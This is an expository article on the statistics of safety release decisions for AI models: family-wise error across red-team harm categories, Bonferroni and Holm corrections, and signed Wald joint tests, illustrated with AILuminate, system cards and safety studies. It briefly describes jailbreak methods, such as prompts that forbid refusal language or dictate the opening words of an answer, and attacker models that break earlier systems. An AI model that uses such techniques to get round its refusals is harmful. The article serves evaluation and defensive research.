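# Declaring an AI model safe across many red-team categories: Bonferroni correction, joint Wald tests and family-wise error

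## The decision to declare a model safe, and the statistics it needs

Before releasing a large language model, developers test it for harmful behaviour, usually one kind of harm at a time. In this testing, called red-teaming, people or other models write prompts meant to draw out help with a weapon, encouragement of self-harm or hateful text, and a grader marks each response as safe or unsafe. This gives a failure rate for each category of harm, and the developer has to use all of these rates to make one decision about whether to release the model.

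Every rate on the list is an estimate from a limited number of prompts, so chance can make a safe category look dangerous or a dangerous one look safe. A decision based on a dozen such estimates has a dozen chances to go wrong, which statisticians call the multiple testing problem. An evaluator has three main ways to handle it: tighten each category's test to allow for the number of categories (the Bonferroni correction), pool all the categories in one joint test (usually a Wald test), or require every category to pass its own test with no correction. These methods can disagree about the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from an earlier choice about whether to require evidence of danger to stop a release or evidence of safety to allow one.

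### How developers report harm categories

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI-industry association MLCommons, covers 12 hazard categories (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). Five concern physical harm: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five concern other harms: intellectual property, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and privacy. The remaining two, sexual content and specialized advice, count as hazards only in some settings. The official test set holds 1,000 prompts in each category, 12,000 in all, and MLCommons keeps it confidential so that developers cannot fit their models to it. A panel of language models judges the responses, and human raters check a small share. Each system receives a grade on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent, both overall and for each hazard. The benchmark leaves the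 release decision to the developer, and Ghosh and colleagues warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

Developers also publish system cards, which describe a model and the tests it went through before release, but these give a statistician less to work with. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) spreads its results over several tables. One covers difficult conversations taken from real use, and others cover image inputs and tasks in which the model acts through tools. A table for users under 18 has six categories: self-harm, eating disorders, emotional reliance, sexual content, gore, and age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. Another table gives refusal rates against a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's training to refuse) on biological, violent and cybersecurity topics. OpenAI prints 95% confidence intervals for the jailbreak results,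 but its discussion of the other harm categories mentions neither intervals nor sample sizes. OpenAI does note there that the evaluations are "subject to some variation", and it describes a decline on hate in the image tests as "not statistically significant".

OpenAI doesn't give a pass mark for these categories either. It says it runs the tests to ensure that the model's underlying behaviour "meets our safety bar", but it attaches no number to the bar. Instead, it reports that GPT-6 Astra did as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, or better on all the safety evaluations. Anthropic took a similar approach in its system card for Claude Opus 5. It reported high rates of harmless responses to single harmful requests, behaviour over longer conversations in line with Opus 4.8, and fewer failed or borderline responses than Opus 4.8 on election integrity. Such comparisons are useful, but they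 don't show whether a model is safe enough. A model whose failure rate in some category falls from 4% to 2% has improved a great deal, but it is still unsafe if the highest acceptable rate is 1%.

The same gap appears in tests of dangerous capabilities, where developers do have named thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November system card, agreed with the company that its new model had not crossed the next biology threshold, but complained that readers could not tell what higher number would have crossed it. Developers can also repair a model before releasing it. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that its two newest models had become easier to jailbreak and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests before release. If a developer tests a repaired model again, the new tests add more chances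 for error.

To turn a list of results into a test, an evaluator needs the number of prompts and unsafe responses in each category, and a limit fixed before anyone sees the data. AILuminate provides the dimensions for an example, but the limit has to come from another source.

### One category: failure rate, tolerance and the parts of a test

Suppose a developer tests a model in 12 categories with 1,000 prompts in each. A category's failure rate is the probability that the model responds unsafely to a prompt drawn from that category's pool. The developer can only estimate this rate. If the model gives 8 unsafe responses to the 1,000 hate prompts, the estimate is 0.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.35% to 1.6%. A category counts as unsafe if its true failure rate is at or above the tolerance, which here is 1% for every category. The accepted rate of error is 5%. Both are round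 figures for illustration. In practice, an evaluator might want a stricter tolerance for help with nerve gas than for financial advice that lacks a disclaimer, and the methods can handle unequal tolerances with little trouble.

The interval shows why a percentage is of little use without its sample size. A developer who tries 100 prompts and sees no unsafe responses can report a perfect score, but a model with a true failure rate of 1% would get that score 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37).

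A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a statement that the evaluator keeps unless the data make it hard to believe. For the hate category, the null can be that the true rate of unsafe responses is below 1%, and so within tolerance. The evaluator rejects this null if the count of unsafe responses is too high to attribute to chance. A model with a true rate just under 1% gives about 10 unsafe responses in 1,000 on average. The binomial distribution, which describes the number of failures in a fixed number of independent trials, puts the chance of 15 or more at 8.2% and the chance of 16 or more at 4.8%. An evaluator who accepts at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the null therefore sets the cut-off at 16.

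The 5% is the test's level, the ceiling the evaluator sets on the probability of rejecting a true null. The 4.8% is its size, the highest actual probability of that error. The two differ because unsafe responses come in whole numbers and no cut-off gives exactly 5%. Statisticians call such a gap a size distortion. When the size is below the level, as it is here, the test is conservative, and the evaluator loses a little ability to detect harm. A size above the level is worse, because the evaluator can then reject a true null more often than the stated 5%.

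Power is the probability that the test rejects the null when the null is false, and it depends on how far the true failure rate is above the tolerance. If the true failure rate for hate is 2%, twice the tolerance, the count reaches 16 in about 85% of tests. If the true rate is 1.5%, the count reaches 16 in only about 43% of tests, so the evaluator misses the problem more often than not.

The evaluator can instead reverse the null hypothesis, assuming that the hate category is unsafe, with a true rate of 1% or more, and rejecting this only if the count of unsafe responses is too low to be plausibly due to chance. At a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance of 5 or fewer unsafe responses is 6.6%, which exceeds the 5% level, and the chance of 4 or fewer is 2.9%. The evaluator therefore rejects the null at 4 or fewer, and the test's size is 2.9%. Power is now the chance of recognising a safe category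 as safe. It is about 95% for a category with a true rate of 0.2% but only 44% for one with a true rate of 0.5%, even though 0.5% is half the tolerance.

The two tests use the same 1,000 responses but need not lead to the same decision. The evaluator can conclude that the category is unsafe if 16 or more responses are unsafe, and that it is safe if 4 or fewer are. A count from 5 to 15 rejects neither null. The model with 8 unsafe hate responses falls in this range, so an evaluator has no grounds to object to it after assuming it is safe, or to approve it after assuming it is dangerous.

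These calculations assume that the 1,000 prompts are independent draws, but real prompts may not be. Ghosh and colleagues, for example, let suppliers write some prompts as variants of an original seed, provided that they were not essentially the same prompt. In an extreme case, if there were 100 seeds with 10 variants each and the model handled all the variants of a seed alike, the 1,000 prompts would give no more information than 100.

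### Twelve categories: how errors add up

An evaluator who runs the first of these tests in all 12 categories has to think about the set as a whole. Suppose that every category is in fact within tolerance. Each test at the 5% level then avoids a false rejection with probability 0.95. If the tests are independent, the probability that all 12 avoid one is 0.95 multiplied by itself 12 times, or 0.54. That leaves

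1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46,

a 46% chance that at least one category sets off an alarm for no good reason. This is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false rejection among a set of tests. An evaluator who meant to wrongly refuse a safe model one time in twenty would be doing it nearly every other time.

This figure is the worst case, in which every category has a true rate exactly at the tolerance and every test has the full 5% false-alarm rate. With the exact size of 4.8%, the family-wise error rate is 44%. If every category had a true rate of 0.5%, a count of 16 would be so rare that the chance of any false alarm among the 12 categories would be below one in a thousand. Multiplicity is therefore a serious problem mainly for models that are close to the limit in many categories.

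The 46% figure also assumes that sampling errors are independent across categories. For a given model, this holds if the evaluator samples each category's prompts separately, even if the model's true failure rates are high for both violent crimes and weapons. It fails when something links the samples, for instance when a supplier uses one jailbreak template to write prompts for many categories. False alarms then tend to occur together, and the chance of at least one usually drops below 46%.

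The number of categories is also partly a matter of choice, so the worst-case family-wise error rate can change even when the model does not. Ghosh and colleagues let users of their standard leave out the two contextual hazards where these do not apply, which leaves 10 categories and a rate of 40%. Their specialized-advice category combines elections, finance, health and law. Splitting this category into four, while keeping the contextual hazards, would give 15 categories and a rate of 54%.

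### Two null hypotheses for one release decision

The two nulls for a single category have counterparts for the whole model. The all-safe null is the hypothesis that every category is within tolerance. Statisticians call it an intersection null because it is true only if all 12 statements, one per category, are true. The some-unsafe null is the hypothesis that at least one category is at or above tolerance. It is called a union null because any one of 12 statements is enough to make it true. Exactly one of the two nulls holds for any model, and the evaluator chooses which to assume at the start and which to prove from the data.

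The choice of null determines the release rule. Under the all-safe null, the evaluator uses a detection rule, which releases the model unless the data show that some category is unsafe. Under the some-unsafe null, the evaluator uses a certification rule, which releases the model only if the data show that every category is safe. Either rule can lead to a false pass, in which an unsafe model is declared safe, or a false alarm, in which a safe model is refused. The 5% level limits only one of these errors, and the null determines which one.

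| | All-safe null | Some-unsafe null |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | All 12 categories are below 1% | At least one category is at 1% or above |
| Release rule | Detection: release unless the data show harm | Certification: release only if the data show safety |
| Error that the 5% level limits | False alarm | False pass |
| Error that depends on the test's power | False pass | False alarm |

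A model that never fails in 11 categories but has a true failure rate of 1.5% in the twelfth is unsafe by the evaluator's definition. Under the detection rule, with an uncorrected test in each category, the evaluator releases this model whenever the twelfth category produces 15 or fewer unsafe responses, which happens about 57% of the time. The test still meets its significance level, because that level limits only false alarms. Under a certification rule that requires 4 or fewer unsafe responses in every category, the same model passes less than once in a thousand tests.

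The 46% figure is the chance of at least one false rejection across the 12 tests, and under the detection rule one false rejection is enough to refuse a safe model. If the evaluator instead assumed in each test that the category was unsafe, a false rejection would wrongly clear that category, but that error alone would not release a model that must be cleared in all 12. The number of categories alone therefore does not justify correcting the tests.

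### What a failure rate refers to

All of these probabilities concern a prompt drawn from the category's prompt pool. For AILuminate, that pool is fairly well defined, because Ghosh and colleagues drew the official set and a practice set of equal size at random from one larger group of prompts. A result on the official set supports a conclusion about that group, and it applies to what people will type into a chatbot only if the group resembles what they type.

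Test prompts often differ from ordinary use by design. OpenAI built its main harm benchmark around conversations that its existing models were not yet handling well, because those models had come close to full marks on the older, easier tests. It cautions that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic", and adds a similar warning to the results for users under 18. A model that fails on 2% of such prompts may fail far less often in ordinary use. A 1% tolerance therefore has no meaning until the evaluator has said which pool of prompts it applies to, since a 1% limit is much stricter on hard prompts than on everyday ones.

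This kind of selection also biases comparisons in favor of a new model over an old one. The fixed jailbreak prompts in the GPT-6 Astra card came from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI notes that the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that contributed nothing to Astra's training data, which guards against Astra having simply learned the test, but the comparison is still uneven because the prompts were aimed at Astra's predecessors.

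A pool of prompts can also be too easy. AILuminate's prompts imitate two kinds of user, one who asks for harmful content outright and one who knows a few simple tricks, such as posing as a safety researcher. Ghosh and colleagues left out the expert attacker who refines a prompt in response to the model's answers, and every test is a single prompt with a single response. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI measures resistance to repeated attempts separately. In its tests with adaptive attackers, the model gets credit at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n*. A model can be well within a category's tolerance for single prompts and still do badly on that measure.

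The grader is also part of the definition. With a tolerance as low as 1%, small grading errors can outweigh the failure rate being measured. If a category has a true failure rate of 0.5%, and the grader catches every unsafe response but also flags 1% of the safe ones, the measured rate will be about 1.5%, and a safe category will look unsafe. Graders can also miss unsafe responses. Under the guidance from Ghosh and colleagues, annotators tend to mark truly ambiguous responses as benign. They also count a response as a violation if it breaks the rules of any category, so a reply to a privacy prompt can be marked unsafe for reasons unrelated to privacy. The running example optimistically assumes a grader that makes no mistakes.

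Finally, the tested system may differ from the one that people use. OpenAI ran its main harm evaluations on the model without safeguards such as the classifiers that screen conversations in production, but it left the protections for minors on when it tested the under-18 categories. It also advises against directly comparing most scores with those from earlier cards, because policies, graders and datasets change. A developer that certifies a model at 1% this year and its successor at 1% next year may therefore have applied different standards.

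## The case for correcting each category's test: Bonferroni and its refinements

The direct way to hold the overall error rate at 5% across 12 tests is to make each test stricter. Under the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator divides the 5% equally among the categories and runs each test at the 0.42% level. The evaluator then flags a category at 20 unsafe responses in 1,000, instead of 16 without the correction. The 5% limit is guaranteed however the categories depend on one another, and the correction works with exact tests on small counts. The guarantee also covers the result for each individual category, so the developer knows which ones to repair.

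### Why dividing the level works

Hemerik (2026), in *Multiple Testing*, an introductory text on the subject, derives the correction from Boole's inequality, also called the union inequality. It states that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities. Let A₁ be the event that the first test rejects a true null, A₂ the same event for the second test, and so on up to K tests. If each test runs at level α/K, then

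P(A₁ or A₂ or … or A_K) ≤ P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(A_K) ≤ K × α/K = α.

The sum counts an outcome twice if two tests err together, so overlap can only make the sum too large. The evaluator therefore doesn't need to know how the errors are related. The ceiling is 5% whether a supplier used one jailbreak template in all 12 categories or in none. It also holds when some categories are unsafe. Only a true null can produce a false rejection, so if three of the 12 categories are unsafe, the sum for the detection rule has nine terms and the ceiling falls to 3.75%.

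Each test has to produce a valid p-value. A p-value is the probability, calculated at the boundary of the null hypothesis, of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. It is valid if, when the null is true, the probability that it falls below any level c is at most c. An exact binomial calculation meets this condition with any number of prompts, so the evaluator doesn't need a normal approximation, which can be very inaccurate this far into the tail.

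At a true failure rate of 1%, the chance of 19 or more unsafe responses is 0.69% and the chance of 20 or more is 0.33%, so 20 is the lowest cut-off within the 0.42% level. If all 12 categories sit exactly at the tolerance and the samples are independent, the chance of any false alarm is 3.88%. The union inequality gives an upper bound of 3.95%, so it accounts for only 0.07 percentage points of the gap between 3.88% and the permitted 5%. The rest arises because unsafe responses are counted in whole numbers.

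The same division works if the evaluator assumes that each category is unsafe and looks for evidence of safety. A category then passes with at most 2 unsafe responses, compared with at most 4 without the correction.

| | No correction | Bonferroni, 12 categories |
|---|---|---|
| **Looking for harm: flag a category at** | 16 or more | 20 or more |
| Chance of any false flag, all categories at 1% | 44% | 3.9% |
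| Chance of flagging a category at 2% | 85% | 53% |
| Chance of flagging a category at 1.5% | 43% | 12% |
| **Looking for safety: clear a category at** | 4 or fewer | 2 or fewer |
| Chance of any false clearance, all categories at 1% | 29% | 3.2% |
| Chance of clearing a category at 0.2% | 95% | 68% |
| Chance of clearing a category at 0.5% | 44% | 12% |

Under the detection rule, the correction reduces false alarms but increases false passes. If one category has a failure rate of twice the tolerance and the rest are clean, the uncorrected test misses it 15% of the time and the corrected test 47% of the time. The correction is therefore a poor choice for anyone who worries more about releasing a dangerous model than about delaying a safe one.

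When the null hypothesis for each category is that the model is unsafe there, the correction limits the chance of wrongly clearing any category. This protection is useful to a developer who publishes a list of cleared categories or permits a model's uses one at a time. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an organisation tests several rules for deploying AI in a workflow. The null for each rule is that its error rate is at or above a limit, and the organisation approves the rule if an exact binomial test rejects that null. It then chooses among the approved rules using the same data, so it needs every approval to be correct. A developer who releases a model only if all 12 categories pass has less need for the correction, because wrongly clearing one category is not enough to release the model.

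The correction also widens the range of inconclusive counts from 5–15 to 3–19. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing medical and other high-stakes AI systems before deployment, classifies results as pass, fail or inconclusive. It corrects for multiple tests so that false fails do not accumulate across its five dimensions.

### Getting more from the same tests

Statisticians have found several ways to recover some of the lost power. Suppose an evaluator tests only four categories and the model gives 19 unsafe responses on hate, 18 on privacy, 17 on defamation and 16 on violent crimes. The p-values are 0.69%, 1.38%, 2.64% and 4.79%. Without a correction, the evaluator would flag all four at the 5% level. Bonferroni lowers the level to 5%/4 = 1.25%, so the evaluator flags only hate.

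Šidák's correction replaces the inequality with the exact figure for independent tests. If each of four tests runs at level c, the chance of no errors is (1 − c)⁴, and setting this to 95% gives c = 1 − 0.95^(1/4) = 1.27%. Privacy, at 1.38%, is still above that level. With 12 categories, the level rises from 0.417% to 0.427%, and the cut-offs stay at 20 and 2. The gain is small, and Hemerik warns that the method can exceed its stated error rate when errors are negatively correlated. *Certified Domain Consistency for Multi-Domain Retrieval* (2026), which sets bounds on contamination in search results, keeps Bonferroni for this reason. Switching to Šidák moved its certified figure for one dataset only from 0.709 to 0.693.

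Holm's procedure makes no assumption about dependence and never rejects fewer nulls than Bonferroni. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with α/4. If that test rejects, three nulls remain, so the evaluator compares the next p-value with α/3, then the following ones with α/2 and α, stopping at the first test that fails to reject. In the example, the p-value for hate is below 1.25% and the one for privacy is below 1.67%, but the one for defamation is 2.64%, above its level of 2.5%. The evaluator therefore flags hate and privacy and stops before testing violent crimes, even though its p-value is below the final level of 5%.

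This procedure keeps the chance of any false rejection at or below α. Suppose N of the nulls are true. Before the procedure first rejects a true null, it can have rejected only false ones, so at least N nulls remain and the p-value threshold is at most α/N. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the N true nulls to have a p-value at or below α/N. By the union inequality, the chance of that is at most N × α/N = α.

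Holm's procedure helps most when many nulls are false, which under a certification rule means that the model is safe in nearly every category. Take a model with 2 unsafe responses in each of eight categories, 3 in each of three others and 4 in the last. With Bonferroni, the evaluator clears only the first eight. With Holm, those eight clearances raise the level for the remaining four to 1.25%, which is enough to clear a count of 3 (p = 1.01%), and the last category is then tested at the full 5%, so all 12 pass. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026), a study of automated evaluation, reports a similar case at a 2.5% tolerance, in which one candidate rule passed under Holm after six other rejections but was excluded under Bonferroni.

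Holm's procedure leads to the same release decision as Bonferroni under a detection rule, where one flagged category is enough to refuse the model. Holm's first step is the Bonferroni test, so it flags nothing unless Bonferroni does. If Bonferroni flags a category, Holm may add others to the list for repair.

Holm's procedure is a special case of closed testing. For every possible group of categories (15 groups when there are four categories), the evaluator tests the hypothesis that all the categories in the group are safe. The evaluator then flags a category only if the test rejects for every group that contains it. Using a Bonferroni test for each group gives exactly Holm's result. Defamation is not flagged because the test does not reject for the group containing only defamation and violent crimes, where the smaller p-value is 2.64%, above the 2.5% level.

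The evaluator can use a stronger test there. Simes' test rejects the null for a group of m categories if the smallest p-value is at most α/m, or the second smallest is at most 2α/m, and so on up to the largest at α. For defamation and violent crimes, the larger p-value is 4.79%, below 5%, so the test rejects the group's null. It also rejects the null for every other group, so the evaluator flags all four categories. Simes' test can also change the release decision. If two of four categories had 18 unsafe responses each, their p-values of 1.38% would be too high for Bonferroni, but the second smallest would be well below the Simes threshold of 2α/4 = 2.5%. Simes' test requires a mild assumption about dependence. Hemerik considers the test "usually valid in practice" and notes that dependence structures that break it are hard to find.

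All of these methods use only the p-values. An evaluator who has the individual responses can also account for how errors are correlated across categories, using the resampled maximum statistic, or maxT. Suppose the prompts in all four categories come from the same set of jailbreak templates. The evaluator draws templates at random with replacement, keeping each template's results in all four categories together, and recalculates the four failure rates. The evaluator then calculates how far each new rate lies above the original one, in standard errors (the typical size of the sampling error), and records the largest of the four values. After several thousand repetitions, the cut-off is the value that only 5% of these maxima exceed. The evaluator flags every category whose observed rate exceeds the tolerance by more than this number of standard errors, then removes the flagged categories and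 repeats the procedure on the rest.

When errors are positively correlated, the largest of the four distances tends to be smaller, so the cut-off falls. If every pair of categories had a correlation of 0.5, the first cut-off would correspond to a p-value of about 1.5%, and the evaluator would flag both hate and privacy. The next cut-off, at about 2.8%, would add defamation, and the last, at 5%, would add violent crimes. With no correlation, the evaluator would flag only hate and privacy, as with Holm. Hemerik reports that, on a dataset about riboflavin production, Holm rejected 53 nulls and maxT rejected 74. The version described here, which resamples with replacement, is only approximately valid, and the approximation improves with the number of templates.

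Hiltunen and Rho (2026), in *Improving the Power of Bonferroni Adjustments under Joint Normality and Exchangeability*, get a similar gain without resampling. They estimate the correlation from how tightly the test statistics cluster, and use it to lower the cut-off for the largest one. Their method assumes normal statistics with the same correlation between every pair, and their simulations suggest that it needs about 20 tests, more than the 12 categories here. It is also weak at identifying which tests have real effects. In one simulation with 500 real effects among 1,000 tests, it identified 8.

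None of this helps much in the running example, because sampling each category separately leaves the tests uncorrelated. The common complaint that Bonferroni loses power by ignoring correlation applies mainly when tests share prompts.

### Corrections in current safety research

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 AI benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Safety researchers who do correct for multiple tests often use Holm's procedure. In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026), seven of 16 main tests were significant before Holm's correction and six after it. The test that lost significance was a negative control, where the researchers expected to find nothing.

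*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) shows in more detail how a correction fits into a safety study. It examines mixture-of-experts models, which process each piece of text with a few of their many small subnetworks, called experts. Operators can speed these models up by running fewer experts, and they usually check that accuracy holds. The researchers tested whether the models also keep refusing harmful requests. They gave each model 472 such requests, both with the usual number of experts and with fewer, and a judge model marked each response as safe or harmful.

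Their main family has 21 tests, one for each combination of seven models and three ways of presenting the requests: plainly, with a jailbreak that forbids refusal language, and with a jailbreak that dictates the opening words of the answer. Each test is an exact McNemar test, which uses only the requests whose verdict changed. If the reduction makes no difference, each change is as likely to be from safe to harmful as the reverse, like a fair coin toss. For Qwen1.5-MoE under the first jailbreak, 101 responses turned harmful and about 14 turned safe.

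With 21 tests, Holm's procedure tests the smallest p-value at a level of 0.24%. Under the jailbreak that forbids refusal, the share of harmful responses rose significantly on three models, by 6.6 percentage points on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 9.5 on OLMoE and 18.4 on Qwen1.5-MoE. Two other models became safer. An operator needs to know which models to worry about, and a single verdict on all 21 comparisons would have hidden these differences.

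Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues then tested a repair that runs all the experts for the prompt and the first eight pieces of the response. To show that the repaired model was safe enough, they reversed the null hypothesis. They assumed that it was worse than the original by at least 3 percentage points, and rejected this only if the upper end of a 90% confidence interval for the change was below 3. This is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 3 points, equivalent to a one-sided test at 5%. On 889 new requests, the repaired models were worse than the originals by an estimated 0.6 points for Qwen1.5-MoE, 0.8 for OLMoE and 2.6 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The first two met the margin, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite did not, because the upper end of its interval was not below 3.

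For these new requests, the analysis plan applied Holm's procedure across the three models when testing whether the reduction did harm, but set each non-inferiority test at the full 5%. That is reasonable if each model's result is interpreted separately. If the results are used as a list of approved models, the chance of at least one wrong approval could be as high as 15%, by the union inequality.

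A correction also depends on counting the tests honestly. The researchers fixed the plan for the new requests before generating any responses, but they chose the 21-test family and the 3-point margin after two of the seven models had run. OLMoE's rise under the first jailbreak was still significant when they restricted the family to the other five models. That check could not cover the rises on Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the two models run first, but the new requests confirmed that the reduction made both less safe. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), a study of refusals in models that accept images, groups its tests by the claim they support and states that all the groups were defined after the measurements were taken. A researcher who can see the results can usually find a grouping that keeps a favourite finding significant, and no correction accounts for that.

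### Does the threshold become too strict?

The standard objection to Bonferroni is that every added category tightens the threshold for all the others. Hiltunen and Rho call it "notorious for its low power when tests are dependent", and Arawjo warns against using it when comparisons share test items. If a detection rule uses Bonferroni, a developer could make it harder to flag the model for helping with weapons by adding dozens of harmless categories.

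But the threshold rises slowly as the number of categories grows. For a one-sided test based on the normal distribution, the estimate must lie at least 1.64 standard errors from the tolerance with one category, 2.64 with 12, 3.29 with 100 and 3.89 with 1,000. The tails of the normal curve thin out so fast that a small increase in the threshold offsets a large cut in the significance level. In the running example, the exact cut-off for flagging a category goes from 16 to 20, 23 and 25 over the same range, and the cut-off for clearing one goes from 4 to 2, 1 and 0.

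Bonferroni correction still reduces power, and much of the loss comes with the first dozen categories. The chance of flagging a category at twice the tolerance is 85% with one category, 53% with 12 and 28% with 100. The evaluator can make up for this with more prompts. Keeping an 80% chance of detecting a given excess takes about twice as many prompts per category with 12 categories as with one, and about 40% more with 100 than with 12.

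Dropping the correction also becomes riskier as the family of tests grows. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps a model's error rate within a budget in every subject by letting the model decline to answer. With five groups, removing Bonferroni caused no budget violations in 500 trials. With 57 subjects, removing it raised the violation rate from 0.6% to 14.0%, though the model answered almost nothing in that setting.

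An evaluator who worries that testing minor categories will make problems in serious ones harder to detect can divide the 5% unequally, since the union inequality requires only that the shares add up to 5%. If indiscriminate weapons gets 2.5% and the other 11 categories split the rest, the evaluator flags weapons at 18 unsafe responses and each of the others at 21. The evaluator has to set the shares before seeing the data.

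## The case for one joint test: the Wald statistic and its one-sided versions

Suppose a model gives 14 unsafe responses to the 1,000 prompts in each of the 12 categories. No category reaches Bonferroni's cut-off of 20, or even the uncorrected cut-off of 16, so an evaluator who tests the categories one at a time finds nothing wrong. But the model has given 168 unsafe responses in total. A model exactly at the tolerance in every category would average 120, and would reach 168 only about twice in 100,000 tests.

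Cases like this support using a joint test. Release is a single decision and the all-safe null is a single hypothesis, so the evaluator should test it with one statistic that uses all the data. The total number of unsafe responses is not a suitable statistic because clean categories can offset a bad one. For example, 40 unsafe responses on weapons and 5 in each other category add up to only 95. The statistic has to add up small excesses across categories without allowing this offsetting, and it should also use the correlations between categories.

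### The Wald statistic

The usual choice is the Wald statistic,

W = (p̂ − τ)ᵀ V̂⁻¹ (p̂ − τ).

Here p̂ is the column of observed failure rates and τ is the column of tolerances, so p̂ − τ gives each rate's distance from its tolerance. V̂ is the estimated covariance matrix of the rates. Its diagonal entries are the sampling variances of the rates, and its other entries measure how the sampling errors in each pair of categories vary together. The ᵀ turns a column into a row, so the whole product is one number. Multiplying by the inverse, V̂⁻¹, converts the distances into units of sampling error and accounts for the correlations.

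If the evaluator samples each category separately, the entries off the diagonal are zero and the formula reduces to

W = z₁² + z₂² + … + z_K²,

where z is the number of standard errors by which a category's estimate lies above its tolerance (or below it, if z is negative). When every true rate equals its tolerance and the samples are large, each z is approximately a standard normal variable. W then follows the chi-squared distribution with K degrees of freedom, which is by definition the distribution of a sum of K squared independent standard normals. At the 5% level the evaluator rejects if W exceeds 5.99 with two categories or 21.03 with 12. The same cut-offs apply to correlated estimates, because V̂⁻¹ removes the correlation.

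For example, a model might give 16 unsafe responses out of 1,000 in each of two categories, hate and privacy. At a true rate of 1%, the standard error of each estimate is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000), or 0.315 percentage points. (The textbook statistic uses the observed rate instead, but it fails when a category has no unsafe responses because the estimated variance is zero.) Each estimate is 0.6 points above the tolerance, so each z is 1.91 and W = 3.64 + 3.64 = 7.27. The evaluator rejects the null. With Bonferroni, the cut-off for two categories is 18 unsafe responses in either one, so the evaluator flags neither.

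### The ellipse and the rectangle

The two methods can be compared on a graph with the hate estimate on one axis and the privacy estimate on the other, both measured in standard errors from the tolerance. With the Wald test, the evaluator keeps the null for every point inside a circle of radius 2.45, the square root of 5.99. With the matching Bonferroni test, which also looks for deviations in both directions, the evaluator keeps it inside a square that extends 2.24 from the center along each axis. Estimates of 1.9 in both categories fall in a corner of the square that lies outside the circle, so only the Wald test rejects the null. An estimate of 2.3 for hate and 0 for privacy falls just beyond one side of the square but still inside the circle, so only the Bonferroni test rejects it.

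When plotted in percentage points, the circle becomes an ellipse and the square a rectangle if the categories have different numbers of prompts. Correlation tilts the ellipse but doesn't change the rectangle. If the errors in hate and privacy have a correlation of 0.5, chance often raises both estimates together, so the ellipse stretches in that direction. With 16 unsafe responses in each category, W falls from 7.27 to 4.85 and the evaluator no longer rejects. With a correlation of −0.5, two high estimates at once would be much less likely by chance, and W rises to 14.5.

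*Why Simultaneous (Joint) Tests Instead of Adjusted Multiple Tests?*, a blog post on teaching econometrics, compares the power of the Wald test and Bonferroni-adjusted tests in a simulated regression with two equal coefficients. The null hypothesis is that both coefficients are zero. When the two estimates are negatively correlated, the Wald test in some cases rejects almost every time while the Bonferroni-adjusted tests hardly ever reject. With no correlation the methods perform about equally, and with positive correlation the Wald test does slightly worse.

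This weakens the argument from correlation for joint tests in red-teaming, where the correlation is usually zero or positive. Negative correlation could arise if a grader assigned each unsafe response to exactly one category, but at failure rates of 1% it would be only about −0.01. The main reason to use a joint test in red-teaming is therefore that it adds up small excesses.

### The problem of direction

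Squaring each z removes its sign, so a category far below the tolerance raises W as much as one equally far above it. A model with 4 unsafe responses in each of the 12 categories has a z of −1.91 in each and a W of 43.6, about twice the cut-off. An evaluator who used W as a release test would refuse to release this model because its unsafe response rates are so far below the tolerance.

The value of 43.6 is calculated correctly and is good evidence against the null hypothesis of the ordinary Wald test, that every failure rate equals its tolerance. But the all-safe null allows each rate to be anywhere below its tolerance, so rejecting the Wald test's null doesn't show that the model is unsafe. Correlation can make this mismatch harder to spot. With a correlation of 0.5, a model with 14 unsafe responses on hate and 6 on privacy has a W of 6.46, above the cut-off of 5.99. Neither count is unusual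 on its own. The evaluator rejects only because one count is above its expected value and the other is below, when the two usually rise and fall together.

The test also loses power to detect harm, because its cut-off has to allow for deviations on the safe side. The model with 14 unsafe responses in every category seemed to call for a joint test, but its W is 19.4, just short of the 21.03 cut-off, so the ordinary joint test does not flag it.

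### The signed Wald test

The repair is to measure the distance from the estimates to the nearest set of rates that would count as safe. Pipper, Nordland and Holst (2025), in *A general approach to construct powerful tests for intersections of one-sided null-hypotheses*, develop this idea for clinical trials that measure several outcomes, building on a statistic that Silvapulle proposed in 1992. They call it the signed Wald test. In the notation used here, the statistic is

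SW = the smallest value of (p̂ − r)ᵀ V̂⁻¹ (p̂ − r) over all sets of rates r within tolerance.

If every estimate is within tolerance, the nearest safe set is the estimate itself and SW is zero. If the categories are independent, SW is the sum of z² over the categories above tolerance.

Because SW ignores deviations on the safe side, it needs a lower cut-off than W. *Multivariate one-sided testing in matched observational studies as an adversarial game* (2018) describes keeping the ordinary chi-squared cut-off for a one-sided statistic as "unduly conservative". The right cut-off comes from the worst case under the null, where every rate is exactly at its tolerance. Al Mohamad, Goeman and colleagues (2018) derive it for two independent categories in *Adaptive Critical Value for Constrained Likelihood Ratio Testing*. Both estimates fall below tolerance a quarter of the time, and SW is then zero.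 Half the time exactly one is above, and SW follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. In the remaining quarter both are above, and the distribution has two degrees of freedom. The 5% cut-off for this mixture is 4.23, compared with 5.99 for W.

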